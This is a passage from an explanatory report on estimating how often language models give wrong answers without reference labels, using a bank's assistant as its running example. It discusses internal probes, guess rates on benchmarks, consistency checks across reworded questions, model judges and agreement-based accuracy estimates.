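which subtracts the part of a that points in the same direction as q. With only two numbers in each list, a = (3, 2) and q = (1, 0) would give v = (0, 2). The idea is that much of what varies between subjects lies in the direction of the question.

The table gives the AUROC on the biomedical questions.

| Model | Older probe, trained on biomedical questions | Older probe, trained on general questions | New probe, trained on general questions | Ten samples, no training |
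|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

On the new subject, the older probe lost most of its value. The new one kept much more, but comparing ten samples did slightly better for all four models and needed no labels. The new probe's main advantage is that it adds less than 2% overhead to generating an answer. If the bank trained a probe on overdraft and savings questions and then launched a mortgage, it would need to check some mortgage answers before relying on the probe's scores for them.

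### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The program writes each question twice, for example "Does the bank charge for paper statements? Yes" and the same question with "No". It records the hidden state for each version, then subtracts the average of all "yes" states from each "yes" state, and does the same for the "no" states, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, it trains a probe p to minimize

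loss = (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

over all the questions. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have a loss of 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Across six models and ten question sets, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. But swapping probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 leaves the loss unchanged, so the probe only sorts the statements into two groups, and someone still has to find out which group is true.

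*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raises a deeper objection. It proves that a probe can satisfy the loss perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" whenever a question mentions savings, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be 0 even though it had learned nothing about which answers are true.

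The proof shows only that such solutions exist, so the team also tested what the method finds in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the probe could learn to tell the words apart instead of the answers. When they had a character named Alice give her opinion of a text, the probe could learn Alice's opinion. A bank's documents contain many regular differences, such as those between personal and business accounts. Contrast-consistent search could therefore produce a probe that confidently classifies account types instead of answers, and the bank would need labelled answers to notice.

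The problem of direction also affects other internal signals. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) computes measures from attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Computing these measures requires no labels, but hallucinations went with unusually concentrated attention on the HaluEval benchmark and unusually diffuse attention on MedHallu, a medical benchmark. A user therefore needs a modest labelled set to establish which direction signals an error and where to put the threshold. Answer length can also make such measures look better than they are, and controlling for it lowered some AUROCs by as much as 0.28.

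### Why models guess

A model can have a usable internal signal of doubt and still give a firm answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how models are trained and scored.

The first stage of training teaches a model to produce likely text. A model can learn facts this way if they follow a pattern or appear often, but birthdays follow no pattern. The paper argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound applies to answers from memory, so it matters less when the bank's search step supplies the right passage.

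Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns 0. Developers who choose between versions by such scores will therefore favour the one that guesses.

The paper proposes that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and that graders subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. This removes the incentive to guess below the threshold, but a model can benefit only if its confidence is reasonably well calibrated.

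### How often leading models guess

One benchmark that does penalise guessing is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

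This is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it failed to answer a question correctly, so "guess rate" is a clearer name. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guess rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October 2026 |
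| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |

The guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all its responses. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the other 42%, so about 5% of all its responses were wrong. Artificial Analysis reports a net score of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5, which is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Combined with Opus's guess rate of 50%, this implies that about 65% of its responses were right and 17% wrong. Per 100 questions, Opus gave about 7 more right answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. A bank may well prefer Carbon, since a customer who gets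 no answer can ask an employee.

The guess rate also depends on the settings and the question set. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort, according to Artificial Analysis, and 11% at high effort. Argon's rate was 15% on the previous version of the benchmark, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports, and 4% on the current one. A vendor's update can also change the rate. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the benchmark.

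Artificial Analysis says its overall ranking of models now gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and not guessing a weight of 5%. With these weights, if a model answers half the questions correctly and declines the rest, a first guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

These questions test what a model has memorised, so the bank can't assume that its assistant, which works from documents, has the same guess rate. The bank could measure its assistant's rate by removing all passages about one product from a test copy of its collection and asking 200 questions about that product. The assistant should decline to answer them all, so staff can count guesses without writing reference answers. Some guesses may be true, because the model may remember the bank's public price list, but the documents don't support any of them.

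## Asking the same thing in different ways

Repeated sampling and confidence scores leave the customer's question unchanged, but the bank can also change the question in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. A checker who doesn't know whether the standard account has a monthly fee still knows that "Does it have a monthly fee?" and "Is it free of monthly fees?" can't both have the answer "yes". Metamorphic testing, one of the software engineers' substitutes for a full oracle, looks for answers that break such relations. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) records that researchers now apply it to language models for purposes ranging from tests of bias to checks on generated database queries.

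The table gives an example of each of the main relations.

| Relation | Questions to the assistant | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | What does an arranged overdraft cost a month? How much will you charge me each month for an arranged overdraft? | Both answers give the same fee |
| Negation | Does the standard account have a monthly fee? Is it free of monthly fees? | One "yes" and one "no" |
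| Reversed comparison | Is the premium account's fee higher than the standard account's? Is the standard account's fee lower than the premium account's? | The same answer to both |
| Changed irrelevant detail | The overdraft question from a customer in Leeds, then from one in York | Both answers give the same fee |
| Transitivity | Does account A pay more interest than B? Does B pay more than C? Does A pay more than C? | Two "yes" answers require a third |
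| Probabilities that sum to one | How likely is a cut in interest rates by June? How likely is no cut by June? | The answers add up to 100% |

Rewording a question to the bank's assistant also tests the search step. "What is the deposit protection limit?" and "How much of my money is safe if you go bust?" may retrieve different passages. If the collection contains both the old and new information sheets, one wording might produce £85,000 and the other £120,000. Repeated sampling with a single wording could miss this conflict.

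### What a contradiction proves

Suppose the bank asks n questions in two wordings each and gets 2n answers. In a share c of the pairs, the two answers can't both be true. Each of those cn pairs contains at least one false answer, so

error rate over both answers ≥ cn/2n = c/2.

If the two answers contradict each other in 50 of 500 pairs, the contradiction rate c is 10%, and at least 50 of the 1,000 answers (5%) are wrong. When a relation links three answers, as transitivity does, a violation proves only that at least one of the three is wrong, so the lower bound on the error rate falls from c/2 to c/3.

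The contradiction rate gives a lower bound on the error rate but no useful upper bound. With yes-or-no questions, each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, and the answers in every other pair are either both right or both wrong. If 10% of pairs are contradictory, the error rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

The 5% also applies to both sets of answers together. In principle, every error could be in the answers to the reworded questions, which no customer received. The bank can apply the bound to its customers' answers only if the new wordings are as natural as the old ones, so that the assistant errs equally often on both. If the 500 questions are a random sample, the contradiction rate among all customers' questions could plausibly be from 8% to 13%, so a cautious lower bound on the error rate is about 4%.

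These comparisons are valid only if the relation holds. If a program rewrites "What does an arranged overdraft cost?" as "What does an overdraft cost?", the second answer may correctly describe the charge for an unarranged overdraft. A detail that looks irrelevant, such as the customer's age, may decide which account she can open. If 20 of the 50 apparent contradictions have causes like these, only 30 are real, and the bound falls to 3%. Staff can identify these cases by reading the 50 pairs and judging whether both answers could be true, which is much quicker than looking up the fee.

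### Consistent answers that are wrong

If the old information sheet is the only one in the collection, the assistant will probably give the £85,000 limit however the question is worded, and say that a customer with savings of £100,000 is not fully protected and could lose £15,000. These answers are consistent with each other, so an assistant can pass every test in the table even if all its answers are wrong.

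Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, measured how often right and wrong answers stay the same after an irrelevant change. They asked text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, 1,000 questions, then asked them again with "It must be" at the start of the answer. About 83% of the right answers stayed the same, compared with 33% of the wrong ones. With three other phrases and a second set of questions, the figures were 83% to 90% for right answers and 33% to 48% for wrong ones.

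A changed answer was thus a good warning sign, and checking for one took one extra call. But about 43% of the roughly 500 unchanged answers were false, because the model had initially got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. Some changed answers were refusals, such as a statement that the question was impossible to answer. A refusal doesn't contradict the first answer, so it shouldn't count towards the bound.

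### Chess, forecasts and bail

Consistency checks are most valuable where no expert could supply the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts with chess, which computers play far better than people. A grandmaster can't reliably correct a top program's evaluation of a position, but even a beginner knows that rotating the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling is no longer possible.

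The team tested Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). On 200,000 random positions of this kind, rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one example, the estimated chance of winning changed by 69%. Letting the program examine eight times as many positions made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. An evolutionary search for awkward positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, so a program that rarely fails random tests can still have weak spots.

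For forecasts, the team used two OpenAI models and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A strong negation violation means the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. The monotonicity check uses questions about quantities that can move only one way, such as the 100-metre world record. The Bayes' rule check requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). For the last column, the team instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both questions together.

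| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The stronger model was more consistent, but the special instructions helped only with the check they were written for. The Bayes' rule figures overstate the inconsistency because the team took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just 0.04 counts as strong. The team also asked exactly the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

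The third test concerned bail, where people disagree about the right decision and nobody can observe what a jailed suspect would have done. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions in which the criminal record was clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect's record was worse. The team warns that some of the automatically written paraphrases in its other tests may have changed the meaning, despite a manual check. It also warns that finding no violations would not prove a model reliable.

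### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

A forecast of 60% is neither true nor false by itself, so the contradiction bound doesn't apply directly. Researchers instead measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses the profit a gambler could make from the inconsistency. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the only two candidates in an election a 60% chance. By those forecasts, 60p is a fair price for a ticket that returns £1 if the first candidate wins, and for the same ticket on the second. A gambler who sells the forecaster both tickets collects £1.20, pays out £1 whoever wins, and keeps 20p.

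The paper's version assumes a market in which prices move as the gambler bets, which makes the profit smaller. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its opposite,

guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

A pair of forecasts that adds up to 100% scores 0, while 60% and 60% score 0.04. The team counts a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, and 50% and 60% just reach that threshold. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score 0.06 because the measure gives a higher score to the same gap when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

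Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models, then compared the violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. One check requires the probability of A, times the probability of B if A happens, to equal the probability of both. Violations of this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The researchers note that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

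A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including paraphrase and negation, though its forecasts are worthless. The choice of check matters because only some checks catch this forecaster. One that does requires the probability of A and B to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The forecaster answers 50% for all three, but 50% of 50% is 25%.

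The team also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by adjusting them until they agreed with its answers to related questions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. A developer who trains a model to pass consistency checks may therefore lose a way to detect errors without fixing them. Even a model built to reason, o1-mini from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites.

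### Drowzee and MetaQA

Two tools apply metamorphic relations to factual questions. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from facts in sources such as Wikipedia and uses logical rules to derive new ones. For example, if a writer lives in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, it derives that the writer lives in Japan. It turns each derived fact into yes-or-no questions, including negated ones, and asks the model to list the facts behind its answer. It then compares the people, things and relations in that list with those in its own derivation and flags the answer if too few match.

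Across six models and nine subject areas, Drowzee classified between 24.7% and 59.8% of responses as hallucinations, meaning that they conflicted with established facts. These rates are for questions designed to expose errors, and a model that reached the right answer by an unexpected route could be marked wrong. Drowzee also needs a trusted source, so it is closer to generating an answer key automatically than to testing without one. This would suit the bank, because a program could use a price list with 40 accounts to write 780 questions about which of two accounts has the higher fee, with every answer known.

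MetaQA needs no source. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, have a model answer a question briefly, then write several rewordings and several negations of its answer. In separate calls, the same model judges whether each statement is true. It should accept the rewordings and reject the negations, so

score = (judgements that contradict the answer + ½ × "not sure" judgements) / all judgements.

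Suppose the assistant says that a savings account requires 30 days' notice. If it then rejects two of five rewordings and accepts one of five negations, the score is 0.3. This is below the default threshold of 0.5, so MetaQA doesn't flag the answer, although the contradictions prove that the assistant was wrong somewhere. The mistake could be in its judgements of the rewordings and negations, which is a reason not to flag every answer with a single contradiction.

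The team tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions from three benchmarks. With GPT-4o, an average of 70% of the answers it flagged were wrong, and it caught 50% of the wrong answers. The figures for SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples, were 63% and 31%. The comparison may favour MetaQA, because the paper gives a temperature of 0.1 for all its experiments, and samples hardly vary at such a low setting.

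A smaller share of the bank's flags would be correct. On the largest of the three benchmarks, GPT-4o got 18% of the questions wrong, and the results imply that MetaQA flagged 46% of the wrong answers and about 3.6% of the right ones. If it flagged the same percentages at the bank, where 4% of answers are wrong, it would produce about 525 flags a week, and about 184 of them (35%) would be correct.

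### What a single try hides

All the models in these experiments are old by now. The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark released on 24 November. It shows how much an evaluator can miss by asking a question only once, in one wording, though it relies on reference answers and so is not a method for checking facts without labels.

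*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes an exam of 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants. The tasks are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models were scored on how often they were right on one try, whether they could solve a family within four tries, and whether they were right consistently across repeated runs and variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and 100% within four tries, but averaged 85.8% on consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent at just over 92%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. The weakest model's consistency score was 80 percentage points below its score within four tries.

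A model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries has only an 89% chance (0.97⁴) of being right four times in a row, so some decline is expected. The team also chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the results probably understate reliability on ordinary easy questions. Visual tasks, which a bank's text assistant doesn't handle, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

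The bank could still copy the design. Staff would need about 17 hours to look up the answers to 100 customer questions at ten minutes each. A program can then write three more wordings of each question, and the same answer applies to all four. The bank gets 400 labelled test answers from 100 lookups, and it can see which facts the assistant gets right in only some wordings. It should not treat the 400 results as independent when it estimates the error rate, because they cover only 100 facts.

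## Using other models as judges and as voters

If the bank's assistant gives the same wrong answer however a customer words the question, comparing its answers with each other won't reveal the error. A different language model may not make that mistake, so the bank can show it the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is right. A model judge is a language model that grades other models' outputs. The bank can also have several models vote on the same answers and, under certain assumptions, calculate how accurate each model is from how often they agree.

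### The prompt, the rubric and the verdict

A judge's prompt usually contains the question, the answer, a rubric, and a fixed format for the verdict so that a program can read it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) contains influential early prompts. One gives the judge a reference answer and instructions to compare it with the answer being judged, correct any mistakes, explain the assessment, and rate the answer from 1 to 10.

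Other prompts ask the judge to choose between two answers. One from *TrustJudge* (2025) asks it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then reply A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Because accuracy is only one of six criteria, a detailed answer that gets a fee wrong could beat a plain answer that gets it right. The judge could also pick a winner when both answers are wrong.

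Rating one answer at a time has its own problems. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts, without reference answers. Ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look good on their own. An average of 8 out of 10 therefore wouldn't tell the bank how many answers are wrong. A rubric for the bank could ask only about facts:

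- Mark the answer "wrong" if any fee, rate, limit or date in it is wrong.
- Mark it "wrong" if it omits a condition that would change what the customer should do.
- Ignore length, tone and style.
- If you can't tell, reply "can't tell".

Some verdicts will still be unusable because a program can't read them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, revised 2026) collected 52,500 judgements from seven fairly small open models, and its program could read 94.2% of them. At that rate, 580 of the bank's 10,000 weekly answers would have no verdict, more than the 400 that are wrong. The bank should report the answers without a verdict separately instead of counting them as right.

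### Questions the judge cannot answer

Without documents or a reference answer, a judge model can compare an answer only with what it learned in training. If a bank's assistant gives the monthly overdraft fee as £12 when it is £10, the judge has no basis for marking the answer wrong, because both are plausible fees.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's own knowledge matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. The team removed answers without a clear human verdict and had five of the models judge the rest.

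The table compares the judges' verdicts with human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It separates questions that each judge answered correctly itself from those it got wrong.

| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Expert reference, judge had been right | Expert reference, judge had been wrong |
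|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

On questions they couldn't answer, the judges did little better than chance unless they had a reference. Given a reference, even the small Qwen model agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one. Some of the figures are imprecise (GPT-4o's is 0.16 ± 0.14), but the pattern is the same for all five judges.

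Having the judge write its own reference answer first helped only on questions the judge could answer. When GPT-4o had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, this step raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on those questions. On the others, kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, probably because GPT-4o was comparing both answers with its own mistake.

A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references supplied with the existing benchmark contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. In a comparison limited to questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given expert references, 0.46 when given none and 0.21 when given deliberately altered ones. With references that GPT-4o wrote and people verified, the kappa was 0.61. The bank's specialists could therefore save time by checking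 model-written references instead of writing their own.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar effect. On 500 pairs, a judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 without help, 0.85 with the relevant knowledge and 0.92 with a reference answer. Part of the reference's advantage comes from simple matching, because a correct answer repeats it. The paper concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable but can do harm when many are, as with summaries.

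The judges in the experiment by Krumdick's team date from 2024 or earlier. A current model could answer more of the finance questions and should judge answers to them better. Its training data still wouldn't include a fee that the bank changed last week, so the judge needs evidence from the bank's documents, as in claim checking.

### Preference for its own answers

Judges tend to be lenient with their own answers. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, judges accepted incorrect answers more often, on average, when the answers were their own. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or had written the reference itself, and smaller when it had an expert reference.

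A judge may favour its own output because it recognises its own style. According to the literature review in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so text from other models can benefit too. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Using a judge from a different vendor therefore reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

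Shared mistakes can produce the same leniency without any preference for a style. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied judges that mark an answer as correct if it matches their own. Such a judge approves a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake, and rejects a right answer when it is wrong itself:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(assistant right, judge wrong).

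Suppose the judge is right on 90% of questions, and that when the judge and an assistant are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The table shows the judge's verdict on three invented assistants under these assumptions.

| Assistant's true accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 8% | 4.8% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 89% | 4% | 2.4% | 91.4% |
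| 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The judge overrates the weakest assistant and scores the perfect one below the one that is right 95% of the time. With real models, Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. If the bank upgrades its assistant but keeps an old judge, the assistant's score could fall even though its accuracy has improved.

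The specific questions that Breeden recommends help only partly. "Does this answer give the overdraft fee as £10?" leaves less room for preference than "Is this a good answer?", but the judges in the experiment by Krumdick's team graded only correctness and were still more lenient with their own answers. The overdraft question is safe because it contains the correct fee. If the judge had to recall the fee from memory, it could have the same gap in knowledge as the assistant and make the same mistake.

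### Calculating accuracy from agreement

With three models, the bank may be able to estimate accuracy without trusting any one of them. Suppose the models judge the same set of claims, half of them true and half false. Each model is equally accurate on both kinds, and their errors are independent. If models 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

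Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simple product:

c₁₂ = 2 × agreement₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give similar products. In c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃, the terms for models 2 and 3 cancel and leave (2a₁ − 1)², so

a₁ = (1 + √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)) / 2.

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c, which are twice the agreement rate minus 1, are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For model 1, the fraction under the root is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its accuracy is (1 + √0.64)/2 = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for model 2 and 0.7 for model 3, without checking any of the claims.

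Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, so the bank must also assume that the models are right more often than wrong. The estimates are also sensitive to sampling error. With 500 claims, an agreement rate of 62% has a standard error of about two percentage points. If models 2 and 3 agreed on 60% of the sample instead, the estimate for model 1 would rise from 0.90 to 0.94.

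Shared errors are a more serious problem, because a larger sample doesn't reduce the bias they cause. With independent errors, models 1 and 2 are both wrong on 2% of claims (0.1 × 0.2). Suppose they have learned some of the same mistakes and are both wrong on 7%, while each model's accuracy stays the same. Their agreement rises to 84% and c₁₂ to 0.68. The formula now gives these results:

| Model | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when models 1 and 2 share errors |
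|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The formula overestimates the accuracy of models 1 and 2, which share errors, and underestimates the accuracy of model 3 because it disagrees with them. All three estimates are plausible, so the bank can't tell from them that anything is wrong. The formula would give an impossible accuracy above 1 only if models 1 and 2 agreed on more than 87.5% of claims.

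A fourth model allows a partial check of independence. If all errors are independent, c₁₂ × c₃₄, c₁₃ × c₂₄ and c₁₄ × c₂₃ should be equal apart from sampling error, and a clear difference shows that some errors are related. But the products can also be equal when all four models rely on the same faulty source. If they all read the old information sheet, with its £85,000 deposit limit, and make independent errors in reading it, the formula will correctly estimate how often they report the sheet's contents rather than how often they are right.

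### Latent-class models

The three-model formula is a simple case of a latent-class model, which treats the true verdict as an unobserved category and infers it from several imperfect ratings. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced an influential version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, using the example of several anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. Their method allows a rater to be better at recognising one category than another, and doesn't require the categories to be equally common.

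If three judges label the bank's answers, the procedure works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally true.
2. Use these provisional verdicts to estimate the share of wrong answers and each judge's rate of missed errors and false flags.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each answer is wrong, giving more weight to the more accurate judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates stop changing.

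The weighting can nearly cancel a majority. Suppose the three models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 judge a claim, and only model 1 labels it true. If the claim is true, the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it is false, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. If true and false claims are equally common, the claim has a 49% chance of being true, although two of the three models labeled it false.

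In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios and colleagues (2014) showed how to calculate programs' error rates exactly from how often the programs agree, provided they err independently. When programs share errors, the method looks for error rates that fit the observed agreement while assuming as little dependence between the programs' errors as possible. Its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy on two real datasets. Language models trained on much of the same text may share more errors than this method assumes.

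*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi et al., 2014) uses the covariance between judges' verdicts instead of their agreement. This matters for the bank, where 96% of answers are right. Three judges that approve everything always agree, so the formula above would give them an accuracy of 100%. Their covariance is zero because their verdicts never vary, which correctly gives no evidence that they can tell right answers from wrong ones. If judges err independently, their covariances can be used to rank them by balanced accuracy.

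### Ten verdicts from one judge

Evaluators can save resources by asking one judge for ten verdicts on each answer and treating them as ten raters. Zhang and Martinez tested this with seven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on 250 human-labelled answers to reasoning questions. They used three prompts, one of which omitted the reference answer.

The repeated verdicts were far from independent. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, N verdicts are worth

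N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.8, ten verdicts are worth 1.2, and no number of verdicts can be worth more than 1/ρ, or 1.25. On a set with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the researchers found that ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. A judge that rejects a correct answer once will probably reject it again.

A standard latent-class model treats this repetition as evidence of accuracy. Across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, it always underestimated the judges' errors. None of its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the true value. Zhang and Martinez therefore propose a beta-binomial model, which adds the correlation ρ as an unknown. On the balanced set, 19 of its 21 intervals contained the true value. The beta-binomial model needs at least five verdicts per answer in nearly all cases, and collecting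 more than ten adds little.

Even this model's estimates are less accurate when the judge's acceptance gap is small. The gap is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a gap of 0.85. The estimated share of right answers was off by an average of 3 percentage points when the gap was above 0.8 and 34 points when it was below 0.2.

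Labels are necessary when the gap may be zero or negative. At zero, the verdicts contain no information about how many answers are right. Below zero, the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and without labels its verdicts look like those of a good judge on a different mix of answers. On the harder question set, none of the seven judges had a gap above zero when judging without a reference answer. That set contained only about 24 right answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a bank that lacks reference answers is in a similar position.

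In three settings with a gap of about 0.16, labelling 5% of the answers (five to seven of them) cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 29 points to 3. This overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose labelled sets with nearly the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole. The labels also didn't help identify which of the other answers were wrong, and the bank would need a better judge to do that.

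### How often models make the same mistakes

Different models are less alike than repeated runs of one model, but their errors are still related. Kim and colleagues analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

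Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Some of the overlap is hard to explain from public information. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong, they chose the same option 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection.

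In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models were wrong on 160 of about 12,000 questions, each with nine wrong options. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more 36 of them did.

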